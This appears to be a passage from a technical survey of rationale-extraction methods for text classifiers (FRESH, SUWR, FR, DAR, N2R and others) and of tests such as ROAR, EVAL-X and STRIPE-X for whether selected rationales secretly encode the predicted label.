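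Its average loss is then 0.441 nats, compared with 0.611 for always showing $a$. Showing $c$ together with the feature it points to would lower the loss to 0.325, but would require showing one more feature. So if the penalty per feature is between 0.116 and 0.252, the best selector hides $c$ and shows one feature.

When the selector displays this value, the label agrees with it 90% of the time, compared with only 70% among all inputs that have the value. The selection therefore encodes the label by Puli and colleagues' definition, although the predictor hasn't learned the code and still gives a probability of 0.7. REAL-X removes the reward for meaningless selections such as background pixels, but not the reward for showing only the evidence that supports a label the selector has already inferred. This would explain how REAL-X could beat the leak-free limit that Oosterhuis and colleagues computed.

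Long texts also raise a practical problem, because the predictor would have to judge short rationales without ever having trained on one. A random mask keeps about 72 words of a 145-word review, and the chance that it keeps 14 or fewer is below $10^{-24}$. Sparser random masks would fix the mismatch, but the words they keep would contain little sentiment. This version of REAL-X is close to the experiment in *Exploring Practical Gaps* that froze a predictor trained on fresh random selections of beer reviews. The model in that experiment did not work at all.

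The same mismatch may have affected results on images. Oosterhuis and colleagues found REAL-X less accurate on pictures of digits and clothing than a method that shows the same pixels of every image. They suspect overfitting through leakage and the random masks themselves.

### Extracting first and training the predictor afterwards

FRESH also prevents the two networks from adapting to each other, but it selects the words before training the predictor. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score each word's importance. A simple rule then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the continuous span with the highest total score, up to a preset share of the text. A new classifier, trained only on these extracts, makes the predictions.

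Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with RNP and with Bastings and colleagues' model, using the pretrained language model BERT in every network. The scores below are F1 for the predicted label, averaged over classes. Each is the better of two results, from selecting separate words or a continuous span. In MultiRC, the model reads a passage and decides whether an answer to a question about it is correct.

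| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | RNP | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST movie sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Movie reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

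FRESH was also much more stable. On the movie sentences, RNP's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five runs, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, which often selected the whole text or nothing. Jain and colleagues cut these models' selections to the required length at test time, so the predictors received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

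If the selections encode the label, the second classifier in FRESH can still learn the code, because it trains on pairs of extracts and labels and will use any regular link between them. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that, like the last step of FRESH, retrains a classifier on masked inputs.

Unlike the RNP selector, the FRESH selector gets no reward for encoding the label in its selections. If it happened to produce the 52-to-48 punctuation split from the earlier example, learning that split could lower the new classifier's loss by less than 0.001 nats, and no feedback would widen the split as it can in RNP.

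The first classifier could create a stronger link, because it has learned the task and may attend to praise when it leans towards a positive label and to complaints when it leans towards a negative one. Its extracts from mixed reviews would then be one-sided, and the second classifier would be more accurate than the words justify. Jacovi and Goldberg could guess FRESH's decisions from the masks more often than chance on every dataset, so the masks do contain some signal, though it may not be of this kind.

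A user study gives some evidence that FRESH extracts don't encode the label in meaningless words. Three people read each of 100 extracts per task and guessed the label. Their majority answer was right 92% of the time on continuous extracts from movie reviews and 69% on MultiRC. The classifier was about as accurate on each task, although the readers could not have known a code. But with random continuous blocks, the readers were right 84% and 65% of the time, so these tasks made it hard to distinguish good extracts from poor ones. One-sided extracts would also have helped the readers as much as the classifier.

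"Faithful" in the paper's title means that the final classifier uses only the extract. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't readily show why it selected that extract.

### A selector that sees only what it has revealed

SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) restricts the selector instead of the predictor. Oosterhuis and colleagues designed it to meet their condition for avoiding both label leakage and feature leakage: the probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features.

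An ordinary selector reads the whole input, so its choice of features can easily leak information about the features it leaves out. SUWR starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector receives the features revealed so far and either stops or chooses what to reveal next. It cannot hide a feature once it has revealed it. When it stops, the predictor receives all the revealed features.

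Every decision the selector made along the way used only features that are part of the final selection, so changing a feature that stayed hidden can't change the probability of that selection. This guarantee holds however well the selector is trained and whatever the predictor learns.

In the coin-flip example, the selector can reveal $c$ first, then $a$ if $c=1$ or $b$ if $c=0$. This gives the lowest possible loss, 0.325 nats, and the reader sees both the evidence and the reason for choosing it. The order of the steps is also informative.

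Oosterhuis and colleagues train the selector by letting it reveal features for a fixed number of steps and computing the predictor's loss after each step. They weight each loss by the probability that the selector would have stopped at that step, then update the selector's choices with a policy gradient.

The drawback is that the selector must choose the first feature in the same way for every input, because it has not yet seen any of the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the selector may show only one feature and every combination of feature values is possible. They also conjecture that, under the same condition on feature values, SUWR can express every selector without leakage, which would mean that no other leak-free design could avoid this drawback.

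For a beer review, the selector would have to choose its first position before reading any words. The opening sentence is a good guess for appearance. The passage about palate covers only 12.4% of an average review, so a selector that picked positions at random would reveal about seven other words before it found one from that passage. A trained selector could use those words to locate the passage, but they would remain in the rationale, which would look more like a record of the search than a short quotation.

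The experiments use tables and images, where a blind start matters less. On the artificial task with ten binary features, SUWR came close to the leak-free limit without exceeding it. It was also the most accurate method on the datasets with a control flow feature, which it always selected. On one of these datasets, its AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.810, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X. Oosterhuis and colleagues also found that 20.0% of the features SUWR selected there were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% for REAL-X. But Jethani and colleagues had reported better results for REAL-X on a dataset built from the same formulas, with an AUROC of 0.782 and 10.7% irrelevant features. Some of SUWR's advantage may therefore come from how the two teams tuned REAL-X.

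On the clothing pictures, SUWR was more accurate with six small patches than a fixed selection was with ten. It classified one pair of trousers correctly from two patches. On handwritten digits, its advantage over a fixed selection almost disappeared above thirty pixels.

SUWR excludes encoding more strictly than any other method here, but it doesn't remove shortcuts in the data, such as a sentence about colour that helps predict aroma.

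### Sharing an encoder with the selector

Most work on beer and hotel reviews keeps joint training but tries to make the predictor less likely to learn from poor selections. In *FR* (2022), Liu, Wang and colleagues have the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. The encoder first processes the full review, and a small output layer converts each word's vector into a probability of keeping that word. The same encoder then processes the rationale, and another small layer predicts the label. The objective is the same as RNP's.

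An RNP predictor can specialise in the few words that an untrained selector happens to pick. An encoder shared by the selector and predictor should be less able to specialise in this way, because it also has to process full reviews well enough to choose between words.

Liu and colleagues offer a theorem that, at the best solution, FR's predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made only of uninformative words, which would rule out a punctuation code. But the proof has gaps, so the theorem doesn't show that FR excludes encoding. They start from the fact that adding an uninformative word to a review should leave the prediction unchanged, and infer that the selector must keep the same words as before. Two different masks can give the same prediction, though, as in the food review where either clause is enough. They also infer that the encoder's vectors are equal because the masks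 are, although many different vectors can produce the same mask. Finally, a flexible encoder can treat a full review differently from one that is mostly zeros.

Liu and colleagues provided more useful evidence with an experiment that taught the selector a code for the label. They first trained the selector to keep the first word of a beer review if the label was positive and drop it if the label was negative. They stopped when the selector classified a certain share of reviews correctly this way, then trained the whole model as usual on the palate ratings.

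| Selector's accuracy when joint training began | RNP: accuracy | RNP: rationale F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| about 66% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| about 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| about 76% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

Without the planted code, the F1 scores were 65.5 for RNP and 67.0 for FR. With it, RNP's rationales collapsed while its accuracy stayed high, as expected if the code worked. FR recovered most of its rationale quality, but it recovered less as the code became more reliable.

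The F1 scores don't show whether FR stopped using the code, because its rationales could contain the right sentence and still signal the label through the first word. One could check this by counting how often the trained model selects the first word in each class. FR also had an advantage over RNP, because planting the code required training the selector's encoder to classify reviews. FR's predictor uses that encoder, while RNP's predictor started from random weights.

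FR also did well in the test where Yu, Zhang and colleagues first trained the predictor on opening sentences. After 20 passes on palate, FR reached an F1 of 52.9, while RNP and A2R both had 0.6.

### Checking the rationale with a full-text classifier

DAR (discriminatively aligned rationalization) adds a classifier that never trains on rationales. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* after seeing RNP fail on full reviews. For hotel cleanliness, RNP's trained predictor worked well on rationales but labelled every full review negative. For service, it recognised only 1.0% of positive reviews from the full text. A code between the selector and predictor could cause this, but so could training the predictor only on short selections.

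The method first trains a classifier $\hat p_t$ on full reviews and freezes it. The selector must then choose words from which both the frozen classifier and the ordinary predictor can get the label right:

$$\min_{\theta_s,\theta_p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(Y \mid Z) - \log \hat p_t(Y \mid Z) + \Omega(M)\big].$$

If the frozen classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 when it sees only a full stop or comma, the punctuation code has a total loss of 0.693 nats instead of 0. The sentiment word still has a loss near 0 because both networks can use it. Unlike the extra networks in A2R and the three-player model, the frozen classifier can't adapt to a code.

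The frozen classifier has never trained on fragments, so its response to a lone full stop could be arbitrary. If it happens to label full stops positive and commas negative, the selector can use them to signal the label. The selector can also choose real evidence that the frozen classifier labels correctly, plus one extra word that signals the label to the ordinary predictor. Liu and colleagues report that DAR's predictor classified full reviews well in most cases despite never having trained on them. This suggests that the predictor had learned something about sentiment, but doesn't rule out that it also relied on such signals.

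The next table compares rationale F1 when the models select about as much text as people did. The DAR column comes from the DAR paper and the other three from the FR paper, which used the same review collections.

| Rationale F1 | RNP | A2R | FR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 72.3 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Beer aroma | 58.1 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| Beer palate | 65.5 | 57.4 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
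| Hotel location | 47.1 | 43.1 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 37.2 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 33.3 | 38.7 | 39.5 |

FR and DAR both clearly outperform RNP on most tasks and perform similarly to each other. FR uses fewer parameters because it shares an encoder, whereas DAR adds a third network.

### Slower predictors, more selectors and noise

A simpler approach is to train the predictor more slowly. For the FR paper, Liu and colleagues trained RNP with 25 combinations of selector and predictor learning rates, which set how far each update moves a network. Rationale F1 ranged from 34.5 to 72.9, and the best result came when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A slower predictor gives the selector time to improve on its untrained picks before the predictor fits them.

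Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, turned this into a method called DR and gave a theoretical reason for it. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a predictor is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Take a negative review with rationale $Z_i$ and a positive one with rationale $Z_j$. If the predictor's errors on them are $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$, then the distance $d$ between the rationales satisfies

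$$d(Z_i, Z_j) \geq \frac{1-\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j}{L}.$$

If both errors are 0.1, the distance must be at least 0.2 when $L$ is 4 and at least 0.8 when $L$ is 1. A predictor with a small $L$ can therefore be accurate only when rationales for opposite labels are far apart. In hotel reviews, random selections from positive and negative reviews were much closer together than the passages people had highlighted, so uninformative rationales should be too close together for such a predictor to classify accurately. Liu and colleagues also limited $L$ directly with spectral normalization, and rationale quality improved on all three hotel tasks.

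The theorem assumes that rationales far enough apart are probably informative, which is the point in doubt. A code that uses "nice" for positive labels and "poor" for negative ones has rationales with very different meanings, so the predictor can learn it with a small Lipschitz constant. A lower learning rate slows the predictor's learning but sets no upper limit on that constant, so with enough training the predictor can still learn a code.

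MGR (multi-generator rationalization), another 2023 method from the same group, trains several different selectors with one predictor. If one selector picks the full stop for positive reviews and another picks it for negative reviews, the predictor receives full stops equally often with both labels and can learn nothing from them. It can still learn from real evidence, because "lovely" suggests a positive label whichever selector picked it. But all the selectors get their feedback from the same predictor, so they could converge on the same code.

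Also in 2023, Storek and colleagues proposed adding noise to the selected rationale before it reaches the predictor. The selector then can't rely on a single full stop as a signal, but it can get around this by repeating the signal. If noise destroys each selected word with probability 0.2, all five copies of a code disappear in only 0.03% of texts. Liu and colleagues later tested noise injection for *Breaking Free from MMI*, and it didn't improve on RNP. Its F1 was within a point of RNP's on all four review tasks, although the settings had been tuned for RNP.

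### Removing the label from the selector's objective

*Breaking Free from MMI* makes a more basic change. The selector no longer tries to lower the prediction loss, and so no longer tries to maximise mutual information with the label. Instead, it looks for words that produce a strong response in the predictor's encoder:

$$\text{selector:}\quad \min\ -\log \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2$$

$$\text{predictor:}\quad \min\ -\log \hat p(Y \mid Z)$$

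Here $\mathrm{Enc}(Z)$ is the vector that the encoder computes for the rationale, and the double bars denote its length, or norm. Training alternates between the two updates and keeps the usual penalties on sparsity and continuity. Liu and colleagues call the method N2R, for "norm to rationale".

The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A layer of a trained network responds strongly to some directions in its input and hardly at all to others. For example, a layer that keeps the first coordinate of a vector and discards the second maps (3, 0) to an output of length 3 and (0, 3) to an output of length 0. Training tends to align the sensitive directions with features the network has learned to use, so a long output vector suggests that the rationale contains such features.

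In Liu and colleagues' experiment with partly random rationales, the norm grew faster as a rationale became more complete, so it continues to influence the selector at the stage where the prediction loss has little effect.

The change also affects encoding, although the paper doesn't present it as a remedy. The norm of a full stop is the same in a positive review as in a negative one. If the predictor has learned the punctuation code and responds slightly more strongly to full stops than to commas, the N2R selector would do best to pick the full stop in every review, and the code would disappear. An RNP selector would keep using both marks because doing so lowers the prediction loss.

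N2R can still select poor words. The predictor learns from the words the selector picks, so words already selected tend to get a larger norm, much as in interlocking. The selection can also carry information about the label. If "disgusting" has a larger norm than "nice", selecting "nice" implies that "disgusting" is absent, which makes a positive label more likely than the word "nice" alone would. N2R therefore removes the direct reward for signalling the label, but the selection may still contain a signal.

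The main results are averages over five runs with about 15% of the text selected.

| Rationale F1 | RNP | A2I | N2R | N2R + prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The gains over RNP on appearance and cleanliness are much larger than the variation between runs. On aroma, RNP's scores had a standard deviation of 10.4, so a difference of three points is weak evidence of improvement. Accuracy also rose on both beer tasks, from 78.2% to 82.3% on appearance and from 81.7% to 86.9% on aroma.

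In the last column, the selector minimises both the prediction loss and the norm term. Liu and colleagues explain that the prediction loss gives stronger guidance early in training, when the selector has found little of the evidence, and the norm does later. This version has the best F1 on all four tasks, but it again rewards the selector for signalling the label.

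## Testing whether a rationale encodes the label

N2R beat RNP on both accuracy and overlap with human highlights, but neither measure shows whether N2R's rationales still encode the label. Accuracy can't show this because a model can predict the label as well from rationales that perfectly encode it as from rationales that contain good evidence for it.

Overlap with human highlights is only indirect evidence of whether a rationale encodes the label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven datasets with human highlights and distinguishes plausible rationales, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which the model actually relied on. It notes that human highlights usually contain enough to support the label but often leave out further evidence. If a model relies on a compliment that the annotators skipped, its precision falls even though the compliment is real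 evidence. Annotators also disagree. Compared with the majority vote, an individual's highlights averaged an F1 of 0.80 on movie reviews and 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Conversely, a selector can encode the label in its choice of words from a highlighted sentence and still have perfect precision.

More direct tests give a classifier part of the text and measure how well it predicts the label. They differ mainly in the classifier's training data.

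| Score | Classifier trains on | Classifier receives in the test | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (ERASER) | whatever the tested model trained on | rationale | confidence stays high |
| Comprehensiveness (ERASER) | whatever the tested model trained on | complement | confidence falls |
| ROAR | complements | complement | accuracy falls |
| FRESH score | rationales | rationale | accuracy stays high |
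| EVAL-X | random selections | rationale | accuracy stays high |

### Confidence with and without the rationale

The two ERASER scores need no new training. If $m(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(X) - m(Z), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(X) - m(Z^c),$$

where $Z$ is the rationale and $Z^c$ the complement. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. For methods that only rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

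ERASER does not apply its faithfulness scores to selector-predictor models such as RNP, where encoding is the main concern. It describes these models as "inherently faithful" because we know which words the predictor received, and scores them only on agreement with human highlights.

Applying sufficiency and comprehensiveness to RNP wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi et al., 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. Adding the two scores then cancels the full-text term and leaves $m(Z) - m(Z^c)$, which cannot exceed 1.

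In the punctuation example, the selector keeps the full stop from a positive review and leaves "lovely" and the comma in the complement. A predictor that has learned only what the two marks stand for would give the positive label a probability of 1 from the full stop and 0 from the complement, because the comma stands for the negative label. The code would therefore get the highest possible sum. A classifier trained on full reviews would still predict the positive label from "lovely" in the complement, so comprehensiveness would be close to 0. But its prediction from a lone full stop would be arbitrary, because it was never trained on fragments.

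Hsia and colleagues show how far unfamiliar inputs can distort the scores. They train a second network to recognise whether an input is a full text, a rationale or a complement, and which label the model predicted for it. They then add a wrapper around the model that sets the probability of the predicted label to 1 for a rationale and 0 for a complement. The wrapper changes neither the model's predictions on full texts nor the selected words.

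The table shows their results on movie reviews, with the top 10% of words as the rationale. Attention, integrated gradients and LIME are three ways to estimate each word's importance.

| Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency (higher is better), before → after | Sum, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
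| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random words score higher than any real method does without it. (The paper prints the same random figures for BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.04 to 0.91.)

The experiment shows that a higher score need not mean a better rationale. It doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way, because Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper to exploit the scores. RNP could plausibly have a milder version of the problem, since its predictor trains only on rationales and can respond arbitrarily to any other input.

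### Retraining on what is left

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new classifier on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replace the pixels estimated to be most important with a fixed value in every training and test image. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls.

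Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the network was trained on, rather than from lost information.

ROAR can underrate a good selection if the evidence is repeated. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the method removes "great", the retrained classifier can still use "liked". The paper's recursive version of ROAR recalculates the importance of the remaining words after each round of masking, so it can mask "liked" next.

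The gaps left by the removed features cause a separate problem, which also affected complement predictors. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information available to ROAR's classifier into three terms:

$$I(Z^c;Y) = I(Y;Z^c \mid M) + I(Y;M) - I(Y;M \mid Z^c).$$

The first term is the information in the remaining values, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. If the gaps reveal the mask, the last term is zero and does not offset the second. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, removing the selected object leaves a gap that reveals the answer, so a good selection gets a poor score.

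Rong and colleagues propose ROAD, which skips the retraining and fills the gaps so that the mask is hard to infer. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered importance maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the model, but ROAR scores often improved. Blurrier masks tended to score better with both ROAR and ROAD, so ROAD doesn't remove every distortion.

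The plain punctuation code gets a poor ROAR score because it leaves the sentiment word in the text. ROAR doesn't detect the encoding in the example with three coin flips. The selector in that example shows $a$ or $b$, whichever the label follows with probability 0.9, and hides $c$, which determines which one the label follows. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this selection its best possible score, because the complement carries no information about the label.

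### Retraining on the rationale, or on random selections

The FRESH score is the F1 of the classifier that Jain and colleagues train on the extracts. It is the weakest of the scores as a test for encoding because that classifier can learn a code. For example, the punctuation code would get a perfect score.

Puli and colleagues describe the FRESH score as a version of ROAR that deletes the selected features and predicts the label from the rest. They prove that this procedure fails to detect encoding. The conclusion also holds for the score Jain and colleagues actually used, because a classifier trained on the coin-flip selections predicts the label as well as one that receives all three features.

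EVAL-X avoids this by training on random selections, as REAL-X's predictor does. With perfect training, it learns $P(Y \mid X_v = a)$, the probability of each label among all texts with the values $a$ at the positions $v$. Jethani and colleagues then give it the selector's rationales without training it further. They used it to show that L2X's selections encoded the label on the handwritten digits.

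Hsia and colleagues found two encoding methods that score highly on EVAL-X. Both start from the label that a model predicts for a movie review. One selects the words in the review that are most over-represented in training reviews with that label. EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5% with one such word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the model itself. Jethani and colleagues had described a sharp decline in accuracy as the sign of encoding. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a 10% drop, so ten words were enough to pass.

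The other code uses the evaluator directly, searching the review for a word from which EVAL-X predicts the desired label. A single word is therefore enough to match the model's accuracy. When Hsia and colleagues had no access to the evaluator, they trained four imitations of it and took a majority vote. The real evaluator was then right 84.0% of the time from one word and 91.0% from a hundred. As with A2I's attack success rate, the result depends on which network is used for the test.

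The word-frequency code's success under EVAL-X is partly justified, because a word that is much more common in negative reviews is real evidence of a negative review. But the reader doesn't learn that a model first chose the label and then picked only words that support it.

### When the choice itself is evidence

The definition by Puli and colleagues covers this case too. For each possible mask $v$, let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chose that mask and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, for some of the rationales it produces,

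$$Y \not\perp\!\!\!\perp E_v \mid X_v = a.$$

The symbol means "is not independent of". If you already know the selected words, learning that the selector chose them still changes the probability of the label. This restates the earlier comparison of two probabilities as a dependence, which can be measured.

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers three kinds of encoding from earlier work.

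| Kind | What the selector does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position-based | Uses the location of the selection to signal the label | Height for pneumonia, hair colour for a cold |
| Prediction-based | Picks the feature that best supports a label it has already predicted | "Terrible", said of the writer's day |
| Marginal | Uses a control flow feature to choose what to show, then hides that feature | $a$ or $b$, depending on a hidden $c$ |

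In each case, the selection depends on features outside it that help predict the label. Encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model that predicts as accurately as possible, in which a control flow feature determines which of two other features gets the highest weight. If the rationale is the feature with the highest weight, it encodes the label.

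They then define two standards for a score. A score detects encoding weakly if no encoding selector can reach its maximum. It detects encoding strongly if every selector that doesn't encode scores higher than every selector that does. ROAR and both versions of FRESH fail the weak standard because the coin-flip selector gets the best possible score.

EVAL-X meets the weak standard when the score is the average log-probability of the true label:

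$$\text{EVAL-X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X_v = a)\big].$$

The average is over the selector's rationales and the true labels. It reaches its maximum, $-H(Y \mid X)$, only if the selected values predict the label exactly as well as the full text does, for every text. Nothing else about the text, including the fact that the selector chose those values, can then add information about the label.

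Accuracy, which Jethani and colleagues used, doesn't meet even this standard. In the coin-flip example, EVAL-X predicts label 1 from $a=1$ and label 0 from $a=0$, and likewise for $b$. It is right 90% of the time on the encoding selector's choices, the same as with all three features. Its log-probabilities are worse than with all three, because it gives the predicted label a probability of only 0.7. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encodings also matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC.

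The weak standard has limited practical value because a selector that keeps everything also reaches the maximum. Rationale models limit the length of the selection, often so tightly that no selector can reach the maximum. Among selectors that show one of the three coin flips, the encoding selector has the highest EVAL-X score, at −0.441. Always showing $c$ scores −0.693, and always showing $a$ scores −0.611. Neither of these encodes, so EVAL-X fails the strong standard.

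### STRIPE-X and a worked example

Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X (strongly information-penalized evaluator), which subtracts a measure of encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; Y \mid X_v = a)\big].$$

The ENCODE-METER, $\phi$, measures how much the selection itself reveals about the label beyond what the selected values reveal. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The weight $\alpha$ is 20 in all the experiments.

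For the coin-flip selector, consider the cases where it could show $a=1$. It does so when $c=1$, so without knowing the label the probability that it chose $a$ is 0.5. If the label is 1, that probability rises to 0.64. If the label is 0, it falls to 0.17. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of each change, giving 0.041 nats for label 1 and 0.243 for label 0. Label 1 has a probability of 0.7 when $a=1$, so

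$$\phi = 0.7 \times 0.041 + 0.3 \times 0.243 \approx 0.102.$$

The other three cases ($a=0$, $b=1$ and $b=0$) give the same value by symmetry.

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | $\phi$ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c=1$, $b$ if $c=0$ | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always $c$ | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| $c$, plus $a$ or $b$ as $c$ requires | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |

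EVAL-X ranks the encoding selector above the one that always shows $a$. STRIPE-X reverses the order, as it would with any $\alpha$ above about 1.7. The selector that also reveals $c$ ranks highest on both scores, but it has to show two features.

The proof that STRIPE-X meets the strong standard rests on a threshold. A selector that doesn't encode always scores at least $-H(Y)$, which is −0.693 for two balanced classes, because in the worst case its selections are useless. An encoding selector scores at most $-H(Y \mid X) - \alpha\phi$. This is below the threshold whenever

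$$\alpha > \frac{I(X;Y)}{\phi}.$$

The required $\alpha$ depends on the selector and grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches zero, so no single weight works for every encoding. If the text fully determines a balanced binary label, $\alpha = 20$ guarantees a score below the threshold only when $\phi$ is above about 0.035 nats.

The strong standard is also a debatable way to rank rationales, because it places a selector that always shows the first word of a review above one that finds good evidence but slightly encodes the label. That makes sense for deciding whether a reader can take a rationale at face value. It is less useful for choosing between two imperfect models, where the EVAL-X score and $\phi$ are more informative when considered separately.

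### How to compute it

STRIPE-X needs two trained networks. One is the EVAL-X classifier, which predicts the label from random selections. The other predicts which selection the selector made, given the values at the positions in question and either the true label or a blank.

For each rationale, the program draws labels from the EVAL-X classifier. It compares the second network's predictions with and without the label, using the same divergence as in the worked example. The estimate of $\phi$ is the average of this divergence over rationales.

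Each selector requires retraining the second network. Puli and colleagues also describe an alternative that avoids this. A generative model fills in the unselected features many times for each possible label, and the selector then runs on each completed text. If the selector makes the same choice more often with one label than with another, it is encoding the label.

The labels can come from the data or from a model's predictions. With labels from the data, the score measures how well the selection explains the true label. To explain a particular model, one would use that model's predictions instead.

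### Results on simulated data and images

Puli and colleagues first tested the scores on simulated data similar to the coin flips, with two added noise features. EVAL-X scored the marginal encoding at about −0.4 and a constant selection at about −0.6. STRIPE-X scored all three kinds of encoding below the −0.69 threshold and the constant selection above it.

The next test used images made of four patches. A colour patch determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower picture, each showing a cat or a dog. The optimal selection includes the colour patch and the picture that determines the label, while the fixed selection always shows the lower picture. The ROAR score is the loss after removing the selection, so higher is better, as in the other columns.

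| Selection | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Fixed | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR cannot distinguish two of the encodings from the optimal selection. EVAL-X ranks the same two encodings above the fixed selection. Only STRIPE-X ranks both the optimal and fixed selections above all three encodings.

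REAL-X matched the marginal encoding on at least 80% of the simulated inputs when limited to one feature, and on every image when limited to one patch. Its STRIPE-X score was below the threshold in both tests. This confirms that training the predictor separately doesn't stop the selector from leaving the feature that guided its choice out of the rationale.

### Explanations from a language model

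When a language model quotes words to explain its answer, its choice of words can encode the label. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews from a template with two adjectives, such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." The second sentence was either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", which determined which adjective applied to the movie. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the movie and the words it based its answer on.

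In the example, Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it". When the ending reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied, which is marginal encoding. A reader who sees only "resplendent" cannot tell why the model did not select "hollow".

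The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and $\phi$ was 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69. The calculation covered the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 reviews.

Llama 3's prompt contained conflicting instructions to include all the words it had looked at and to select as few words as possible. The second instruction may partly explain the omissions. The template also puts a control flow sentence in every review, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models encode the label in their rationales for ordinary reviews. It does show that asking for complete evidence isn't enough to prevent encoding.

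### Errors in the estimates

STRIPE-X relies on estimates of the probability of the label given the selected values, and of the probability of the selection with and without the label. An error in any of these three estimates can change the ranking.

Puli and colleagues give an example of an error in the label probabilities. The label depends on two features, and two others are pure noise. A badly trained EVAL-X classifier always predicts label 1 from one noise feature and label 0 from the other. A selector that picks the noise feature matching the label then gets a perfect EVAL-X score. The $\phi$ penalty could detect this, but only if the estimate of $\phi$ is accurate. Errors in the label probabilities are a particular risk with short rationales from long texts, as they are for REAL-X's predictor.

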